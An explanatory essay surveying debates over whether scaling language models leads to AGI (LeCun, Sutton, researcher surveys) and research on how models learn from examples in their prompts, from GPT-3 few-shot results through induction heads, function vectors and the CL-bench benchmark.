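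One reply is that the octopus has too little to read. The web contains many accounts of bears, sticks and weapons, and the relations among those accounts carry information about the things themselves. The Othello experiment supports this, since a record of moves was enough for a model to reconstruct a board it had never seen. GPT-2 gave useless answers when Bender and Koller asked it the bear question, but later models answer such questions sensibly. The octopus story was therefore a poor forecast of what text predictors would be able to do.

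The philosophical claim is harder to refute, because if meaning requires contact with the world by definition, sensible advice cannot show that a text-only system grasps meaning. But fewer and fewer systems are text-only. Bender and Koller themselves accepted that a program learning from code together with tests of what the code does would have some grounding, or connection between language and something beyond it. Current models learn from images as well as text, and from whether the code they write runs. How much the remaining dispute matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under an economic definition, a system qualifies by the quality of its advice, whether or not it understands that advice.

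### Yann LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun thinks that text leaves out too much. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that larger language models alone would not produce human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He wants AI to have a world model, an internal simulation that predicts how a situation will change and how an action will affect it.

LeCun proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A generative video model predicts every pixel of the next frame, including the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, which is unpredictable and unimportant. JEPA instead compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can leave out the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. A second system would use these predictions to simulate possible actions before choosing one. *Scaling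 works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 that followed commands to move objects it hadn't seen before. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the idea.

Other researchers share his complaint about text. In a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), the chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that writers leave out everyday knowledge they assume readers share, and that a machine can get this knowledge only by interacting with the world. But it also calls a body a sufficient but not strictly necessary basis for learning cause and effect. A language model that runs programs and reads the error messages also interacts with an environment, though not a physical one.

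The dispute is not yet settled. Transformer reports that language models can complete many long, complicated tasks without supervision, which is more than one would expect from LeCun's argument. But it also reports that they are often unreliable when a job has many steps. For now, simulating actions in advance works only for fairly short, specific tasks. The two approaches also overlap, since Google DeepMind is building large generative models that simulate the world. Physical skill may not be necessary for AGI, since the Levels of AGI framework considers only non-physical tasks.

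### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has also made a mathematical argument against models that write one token at a time. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If this chance is the same at every token and independent of what came before, and if no later token can repair the damage, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

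P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token (e = 0.001), an answer of n = 1,000 tokens would have a 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance would fall to about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. LeCun concluded in 2023 that only a major redesign could fix this problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions describe real models poorly. For one thing, errors are not independent. A model that misreads a question may write ten wrong tokens in a row because of that one mistake. If 0.1% of tokens are wrong but they always come in groups of ten, a 1,000-token answer contains 0.1 groups on average, and about 90% of answers contain none.

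A model can also correct some of its errors, because when it writes out its reasoning it can notice a contradiction and go back. If it fixes 90% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 per token, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 37% to about 90%. The problem returns in longer answers, though, and at 10,000 tokens the chance is back to 37%.

Checking the work in stages raises the success rate. Suppose an agent divides the 1,000 tokens into ten stages of 100, and a perfectly reliable test follows each stage. The chance that a stage succeeds on the first attempt is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. If the agent can make up to three independent attempts at each stage, the chance that all three fail is less than one in a thousand, and the whole job succeeds about 99% of the time. The extra attempts add only about 10% to the text the agent writes.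 Each further attempt allowed cuts a stage's chance of failure to about a tenth of what it was, so for a job a hundred times longer, allowing five attempts per stage is enough to keep the success rate at about 99%.

That result depends on how good the test is. Software tests and proof checkers are close to ideal, which helps explain why models can sustain long chains of work in programming and mathematics. Business plans and legal strategies have no similar test. A model that checks its own plan may also repeat the misreading that caused the error, in which case its attempts are not independent. LeCun's formula describes agents with good feedback poorly, but it is still a reasonable cause for caution about long tasks without such feedback.

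### Richard Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a critic of the language model approach, even though developers often cite him in support of it. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. Supporters of scaling see language models as a perfect example of such methods, but Sutton disagrees because the models depend on an enormous amount of human writing, which is itself a form of human knowledge.

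In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, an intelligent agent needs a goal and has to act, compare the result with its expectations and change accordingly. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, works this way. A driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes and meets a traffic jam after five can revise the estimate without waiting to arrive. The algorithm likewise corrects each prediction using the next one. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system uses the same method.

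The developers can reply that their models do learn from experience, through reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the scores used in this training do not depend on what a person would have said. Pretraining makes the method practical, because a model that already writes plausible code will sometimes pass a test, while one that starts with random text would almost never receive a reward. The resulting reasoning models support Sutton's argument as well as the developers', since imitation alone had not produced them.

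Sutton's criticism applies more strongly after training ends. A worker usually learns from an expensive mistake, whereas a released model keeps the lesson only if the software around it saved a note. Sutton also predicts that systems that learn from experience from the start will overtake those that begin by copying people, but none has yet matched the breadth of a language model.

### Why does a child need so much less data?

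A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. There is a similar gap in driving. The Transformer article reports that its writer qualified for a driving licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system, by comparison, has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation.

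LeCun thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes of visual data, roughly as much data as the text used to train a very large language model. But much of what people see is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so the volume of visual data cannot fully explain how children learn.

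Another answer is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. This can be only partly right, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to store a library, though it might well encode an efficient way of learning. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so scale somewhat narrows the gap in data efficiency between models and humans.

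Whether the gap matters again depends on the definition of AGI. Under the learning definition, which requires a system to match people's efficiency as well as their skills, the gap is close to a direct failure. Under an economic definition, it is mainly a cost that a company pays once before running as many copies of the model as it likes. But the gap also matters under that definition when a job depends on knowledge for which little data exists, such as the habits of one office.

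Some model developers agree that such gaps remain. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI (Fortune, 2026). The improvements he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He sets a high bar for AGI, requiring every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

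### What surveys of researchers show

The best-known evidence of wider doubt is the survey that accompanied the AAAI report of March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and was about scaling them up rather than improving them.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people. The academic majority may also have affected the results. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that researchers who are optimistic about current techniques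 are more likely to join the companies pursuing them.

"Current approaches" have also changed. When the panel began work in summer 2024, OpenAI had not yet released o1, its first reasoning model. Among respondents to the survey's question on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Those estimates may have been far off. Developers have since made large gains mainly by training neural networks further, though the models also use symbolic tools such as proof checkers. A respondent who doubted scaling in 2024 could reasonably regard the training methods behind those gains as the kind of new idea that had been missing.

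A newer survey of 103 researchers, run by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, found less agreement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, and 22.3% said it already existed. The fall from 76% to 52.4% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because the two surveys asked different people different questions and the second sample was small.

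A larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, asked about timing rather than the route. The group surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than respondents had estimated in 2023. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098.

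## How does a model use examples placed in its prompt?

People can often pick up a new task from two or three solved examples, and a large language model can often do the same if its prompt contains the examples. This is few-shot prompting. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt contains none, only an instruction or the question itself. The prompt below gives three examples of an invented rule, followed by an unsolved case:

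```
hot soup → soup cold
tall tree → tree short
empty box → box full
wet towel →
```

A capable model continues with "towel dry". The prompt never states the rule, which is to put the noun first and then the opposite of the adjective. Without the first three lines, "dry towel" might be a likelier continuation. With them, the model gives "towel" most of the probability for the next token, and after that it favours "dry".

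As in all ordinary use, the model's weights stay the same, and the examples affect the answer only because they are part of the input. Improvement of this kind is called in-context learning. The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of a task. According to *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), a fine-tuned model has new weights and needs only the question, while in-context learning needs the examples in front of every question.

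### The GPT-3 experiments

Few-shot prompting became widely known through OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Brown and colleagues objected to fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples for each task, because that much data is hard to collect for many useful tasks and because a large model trained on a narrow set might learn accidental patterns that fail elsewhere. They also pointed out that people don't need so much data. For example, someone who reads two examples of brave behaviour can usually come up with another. They thought that a model might develop a broad set of skills during pretraining and then use the prompt to adapt to a particular task, and that larger models would be better at this.

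They trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, the largest of which was GPT-3. They tested them on more than two dozen existing datasets and on new tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training data. Each test had a zero-shot, a one-shot and a few-shot version, without any fine-tuning. The few-shot prompts usually contained 10 to 100 examples, because the context held only 2,048 tokens. GPT-3's accuracy on four of the tasks varied widely:

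| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| Restoring words spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, even though they were about other facts and could not supply the answers. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions or the expected style of answer were unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the examples helped it adapt. A low zero-shot score can therefore result from misinterpreting the task rather than lacking the knowledge. Removing inserted symbols is a better test of whether a model can pick up an unusual task, though Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning such tasks or recognising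 patterns from its training.

Examples made little difference to GPT-3's scores on the Winograd questions, where it was already close to human performance, or on reversed words, which it could not restore with any number of examples. When GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage, one example lowered its score from 76.2% to 72.5%, but several raised it to 86.4%, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percentage points. Across the tests, the gap between scores with no examples and scores with several often grew with the size of the model.

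### Induction heads

The GPT-3 results showed that examples help, but not how the network uses them. A Transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns attention weights to that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that much in-context learning comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. An induction head works with another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The earlier head adds to "sat" a record that the previous word was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head finds that record, attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely to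 come next. This works even for sequences of random tokens, so the head is applying a general procedure rather than recalling a phrase from training.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled attention heads. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the models became much better at using their context, and induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. They considered this strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models built only from attention heads. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

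Exact copying cannot solve the towel prompt, because "dry" does not appear in it. A head that matched only the arrow would make "soup", "tree" and "box" more likely, since those words follow the earlier arrows. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in larger models also match more loosely, by finding something similar to the current token and making something similar to what followed it more likely. They found heads that behaved this way in translation, where the matching words come from different languages.

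### Function vectors

Two teams found another mechanism in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, describe in-context learning as compressing the examples into a single vector, a list of numbers that represents the task and then guides how the model processes the question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such a vector and inserted it into prompts that had no examples. Their method had four steps:

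1. They ran a model on many prompts showing the same task, such as giving opposites, and recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed the task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.
3. They selected the heads with the largest effect across all their tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
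4. They added the vector to the model's internal activity while it processed a single word with no examples.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 10 of the 448 heads were enough. Across six simple tasks, including opposites, capital cities and past tenses, adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so in Llama 2 the vector reproduced about five-sixths of the examples' effect.

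The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J never gave the opposite of x without the vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it. The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues inserted the vector into late layers, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the layers that follow and does not contain the answer. To some extent, they could also add the vectors for simple tasks together to get a vector for a combined task. The towel rule is such a combination, since it involves reordering words and finding an opposite.

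### Examples as evidence about the task

Induction heads and function vectors are parts of the network, while another account describes what the calculation as a whole achieves. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are usually consistent. For instance, a short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and it can apply the same skill to a prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish".

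Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. If there is a list of possible concepts, the model's prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts, weighting the prediction under each concept by that concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the concept's probability before the examples (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the examples if the concept is correct.

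Suppose that only two rules are possible. A familiar rule has a prior of 0.9 and fits each example with probability 0.2. An unusual rule has a prior of 0.1 and always fits. After n examples, the probability of the unusual rule is

p(unusual | n examples) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^n)

The probability of the unusual rule is about 0.36 after one example, 0.74 after two and 0.93 after three. If the familiar rule also has a 0.2 chance of producing the unusual rule's answer to the new question, the total probability of that answer rises from 0.28 with no examples to about 0.95 with three. This would explain how a few examples can overturn a strong expectation without changing the model's weights.

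Prompts made of examples differ from ordinary text, since real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model can still infer the right concept if each example carries enough information to outweigh this difference. In tests on a small artificial dataset, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those behind the training text, so it describes how a model might select a task it already has the means to do, but doesn't explain how it could do a completely new one.

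### The likeness to gradient descent

Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Some researchers argue that a Transformer can do something equivalent with the examples in a prompt, by adjusting a temporary solution held in its internal activity while its weights stay fixed.

The simplest case is a rule of the form y = wx, where the prompt gives pairs of x and y and the task is to find the number w. For n examples, each step of gradient descent replaces w with

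w − η × (1/n) × Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 6, and that η is 0.2. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives 1.5, the second 2.25 and the third about 2.63, and further steps approach the correct value of 3.

*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) describes a design by von Oswald and colleagues in which one simplified attention layer carries out one step of gradient descent. Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step is (η/n) × Σ y_i (x_i × x). The layer can calculate this because attention computes the same kind of sum, in which each example's answer is weighted by the product of its input and the new input. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues later showed that, with the best settings, such a layer performs one step of a refined form of gradient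 descent, and that each extra layer can perform another step.

Those results come from networks trained on number problems, whereas language models learn from text. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried to connect the two in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, showing that attention can take a mathematical form matching gradient descent. They also found that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning behaved alike in several respects on real language tasks. But similar behaviour can come from different processes, and *From Words to Numbers* (2024) describes the extent to which pretrained models carry out gradient descent as still under debate. One difference is that the formula above gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answers.

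### Which mechanisms do larger models use?

The best comparison of induction heads and function vectors suggests that function vectors matter more. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different sets of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and gave the models prompts with ten examples. Accuracy fell substantially when they disabled the heads that produce function vectors. When they kept those heads and disabled only induction heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as with randomly chosen heads disabled.

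Earlier studies had credited induction heads partly because some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, and partly because the studies used a different measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads usually matter more for that measure, while function-vector heads usually matter more for accuracy on a task shown by examples. The two types seem to be related. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Strong function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000, and many of these had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

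Other work points to a similar link. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract roles instead of particular words. In the towel prompt, the role might be "the noun from the left-hand side". The paper finds that the outputs of these heads can be thought of as function vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the mechanism behind induction is more complex in larger models but still finds a repeated pattern in the context and retrieves what followed it. That is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results if larger models match on meaning or role and rely less on literal copying.

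Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how several examples combine in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They blocked a model's attention to all but one example at a time and recorded the function vector each example produced. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, and inserting the sum into the model had most of the full-prompt vector's effect on its answers. Most of the results come from a model with 2 billion weights and prompts of three to ten examples.

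Some examples influence the model more than others. If the task is to capitalise words, "Paris → Paris" fits both "capitalise" and "copy", while "table → Table" fits only "capitalise". When Wang and colleagues included two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the heads gave more attention to the clear ones. This preference was stronger when the model could use earlier examples to process later ones. This agrees with the Bayesian account, because an example that two rules explain equally well gives no reason to prefer either.

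*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from artificial data to large language models. It uses the same framework for in-context learning and for changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, for example by inserting a function vector. Function vectors have the most direct experimental support as a mechanism, and Bayesian inference is a plausible description of what they accomplish. The evidence that language models perform gradient descent on their examples is weaker. All of this remains uncertain for the leading models of late 2026, because the experiments that disabled heads or separated out examples used much smaller models.

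### Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples

GPT-3's context window limited it to a few dozen examples for most tasks. By 2024 some models could take in 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), and researchers began trying many-shot prompting, with hundreds or thousands of examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that performance kept improving beyond 2,000 examples and was sometimes better than that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. Performance was nearly as high when the model processed each example using only nearby ones and used the full set only for the final question. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having relevant examples available for the question, and less from relating distant examples to one another.

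Models can find a relevant example in a prompt more easily than they can combine information from all the examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, sorted tasks into these two kinds and tested 12 models on them. The best models did well with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens when a few similar examples were enough, but many models had already got much worse at 16,000 tokens when the task required understanding all the examples.

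The gains also level off. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama models sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories. The 8-billion-weight model's accuracy rose until the prompt held about 50 to 70 examples per category (roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total). Shuffling the examples changed that model's accuracy by 2 to 3%. The 70-billion-weight model did better with fewer examples but got worse with the largest number. Extra examples helped most on tasks with a fixed form of answer, such as extracting information from documents, but little with translation, which the model had probably learned well in pretraining.

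Upasani and colleagues suggest that once the examples have identified the task, further ones are mostly redundant and compete for attention. The Bayesian calculation also implies diminishing returns, since a rule's probability can rise only slightly once it has reached 0.93. But it does not explain why extra examples can lower performance. The drop can be steep in small models. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that a model with a billion weights scored 0.687 on one task with no examples, 0.679 with 8 and 0.182 with 128.

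Choosing examples well can therefore matter more than adding them. Upasani and colleagues compared ways of selecting examples and got their best result with just 77, picked for their similarity to the question. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a type of task on which GPT-3 had been weak. A few representative examples did at least as well as larger sets, though the results varied with the model and dataset. When the prompt contained only one example, most models' accuracy depended significantly on which answer that example showed.

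## Do examples teach a model something new, as they teach a person?

A student who works through solved examples can learn a new skill. Examples often improve a model's answers too, but they may do so by helping it recall a skill it already has. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives the case of a few English sentences with Spanish translations, which lead a model to translate into Spanish even though they are far too few to teach it the language. Examples may also lead a model to combine skills it has, as the towel prompt does with word order and opposites. Or they may supply knowledge or rules that its weights don't contain, such as the vocabulary of a language missing from its training text. This last case is the closest to teaching, and it matters most for definitions of AGI that require a system to learn new skills.

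### Examples with random or reversed answers

Early evidence pointed towards recall. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the answers in the examples are wrong. They used six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and up to 26 datasets of text classification and multiple-choice questions. Prompts normally contained 16 examples. The researchers compared prompts with correct answers to prompts with randomly chosen ones, in which a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

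A student who revised from such a worksheet would probably do badly, but the models scored only 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random answers than with correct ones (on average, 2.6 lower in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice). Some random answers are correct by luck, so Min and colleagues also tried answers that were always wrong. With these, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of examples in multiple choice, but its classification performance dropped by nearly 10%.

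Other features of the examples mattered more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points in models that had to produce the label. The examples mainly showed the kind of text involved and which answers were allowed, while the model's judgement about each text came from pretraining. This also fits the finding that performance hardly improved beyond eight examples.

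Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They proved that if the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model can pick up one of those tasks from examples, mostly by identifying which one it is. But neither their proof nor the random-label experiment by Min and colleagues shows what a model does with a rule that wasn't in its training text. The experiment used familiar categories, such as positive and negative, which a model can apply without learning anything from the pairings.

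Reversing every label is a harder test, because the examples then contradict what the model knows. Google researchers tried this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using tasks with two possible answers and giving 16 examples of each answer. They scored the models by the ordinary meaning of the labels, so a model that adopted the reversed rule would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3, the largest model Min and colleagues tested, fell only to about the level of guessing, so the two sets of results are compatible.

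The Google researchers also replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models then did much worse, and large ones only slightly worse. The largest could even infer an arbitrary mathematical rule from the examples and use it to sort lists of numbers into two groups. This is closer to learning something new than reversing "positive" and "negative", which only adds a swap to a skill the model already has, because the number rule doesn't correspond to any familiar category.

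Training Google's 8-billion-weight PaLM model to follow instructions raised its score by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But none of the instruction-trained PaLM models followed reversed labels more often than chance, while versions without this training followed them up to 69% of the time. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that models, including Llama and Falcon, usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. A person told that "yes" means "no" today can adapt after a few slips. These models could learn from the examples, but their earlier training was hard to override.

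### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online, so translating it is a better test of whether a model can learn something new from its context. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and example sentences, and asked them to translate to and from English. A person who had learned from the same material did better than the models of the time. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

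Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book had helped. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model, the book's translated sentences and word pairs separately from its grammatical explanations. They scored 100 test translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their words and letter sequences matched those of a reference translation.

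| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five relevant sentences for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the improvement in translation came from the book's translated examples, although they made up less than a fifth of it. Adding the explanations raised the score for translating into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues found that the extra vocabulary in the explanations could account for this gain. A selection of relevant sentences did even better, with less than a hundredth of the text.

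Gemini did learn something from the book, since its scores roughly tripled and it could hardly have known the words beforehand. But there was no sign that it used the grammar to work out how to build a sentence, as a student would. People tend to learn this kind of task more efficiently from examples that come with explanations. The book was a poor test of teaching, though, because its author wrote it to describe the language for linguists. The model also made some use of grammar presented in a more suitable form. When Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, the model was up to 8 points better at telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one than it was with the whole book.

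The comparison with a person was also weaker than it first appeared. Aycock and colleagues point out that the original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person could have learned from the test sentences during the test. In Google's version, the rater was not fluent in Kalamang and scored their own translations as well as the model's. The studies show that a 2024 model could pick up vocabulary from its context, but they don't establish that it learned a language as well as a person would.

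### A network trained to learn from examples

People are good at using a new word in combinations they haven't heard. A child who learns "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and a network on the same invented language, in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. In a simplified example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles.

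Researchers gave 25 people 14 solved instructions and asked them to answer 10 new ones. The participants' answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer had to be longer than any they had seen. A neural network scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. Its weights did not change during the test, so it had to infer the meanings from the 14 examples.

Lake and Baroni had trained the network, a standard Transformer, on many small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Memorising one grammar would not help with the next, so training favoured a general method of working out meanings and combining them. They also trained it to make typical human mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of one colour, about as often as people had, so the nearly equal scores are partly a result of the training. More impressively, the best version of the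 network got every answer right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its probabilities.

This refutes the broad claim that neural networks cannot combine parts systematically. It doesn't show that examples alone will teach a model to do so, because the network had practised on many puzzles of the same kind, while the people had only ordinary experience of language. On two standard benchmarks, Lake and Baroni tested new words and new combinations of words but not new sentence structures. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a further similarity to people. Networks trained in this way combined rules correctly on unseen tasks, and they learned better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

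Lake and Baroni's method suggests that models could learn better if developers trained them specifically to learn. Language models get some practice at this in ordinary pretraining, since every document has its own names, topic and style, but nobody chooses the documents to build a general ability to learn.

### How much can newer models learn from context?

More recent studies place in-context learning somewhere between recall and learning general rules. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that it goes beyond memorising the training text but is not a procedure for manipulating symbols that would work equally well whatever the symbols were.

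de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that in practice it generalises poorly to unseen tasks. DAIR.AI's summary of the study says that it tested four models on nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. A formal task of this type might be to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples, and differences between models and between styles of prompt shrank. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, and they did worse when the test cases came from a different distribution, especially with chain-of-thought prompts. Their accuracy also varied between tasks with a similar formal structure. Somebody who had understood the rule behind one such task would be expected to manage its near relative.

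Most of these experiments use short, artificial tasks. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tries to measure something closer to learning on the job. Experts wrote 500 documents or sets of documents containing information that models were unlikely to know, such as the laws of an invented country, a programming language with its own syntax or the manual for a new product. Each one took about 20 hours to write, including its tasks. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, and the input averages about 10,400 tokens. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so nearly every success depends on using the new information.

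GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 15.8%, and the average was 17.2%. In one task, the model had to write instructions for sending a drone with hazardous cargo through gusting wind, and was told to skip the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But it left out the airspace request that the manual required, along with the drone's number and destination, so it met only two of the four marking criteria.

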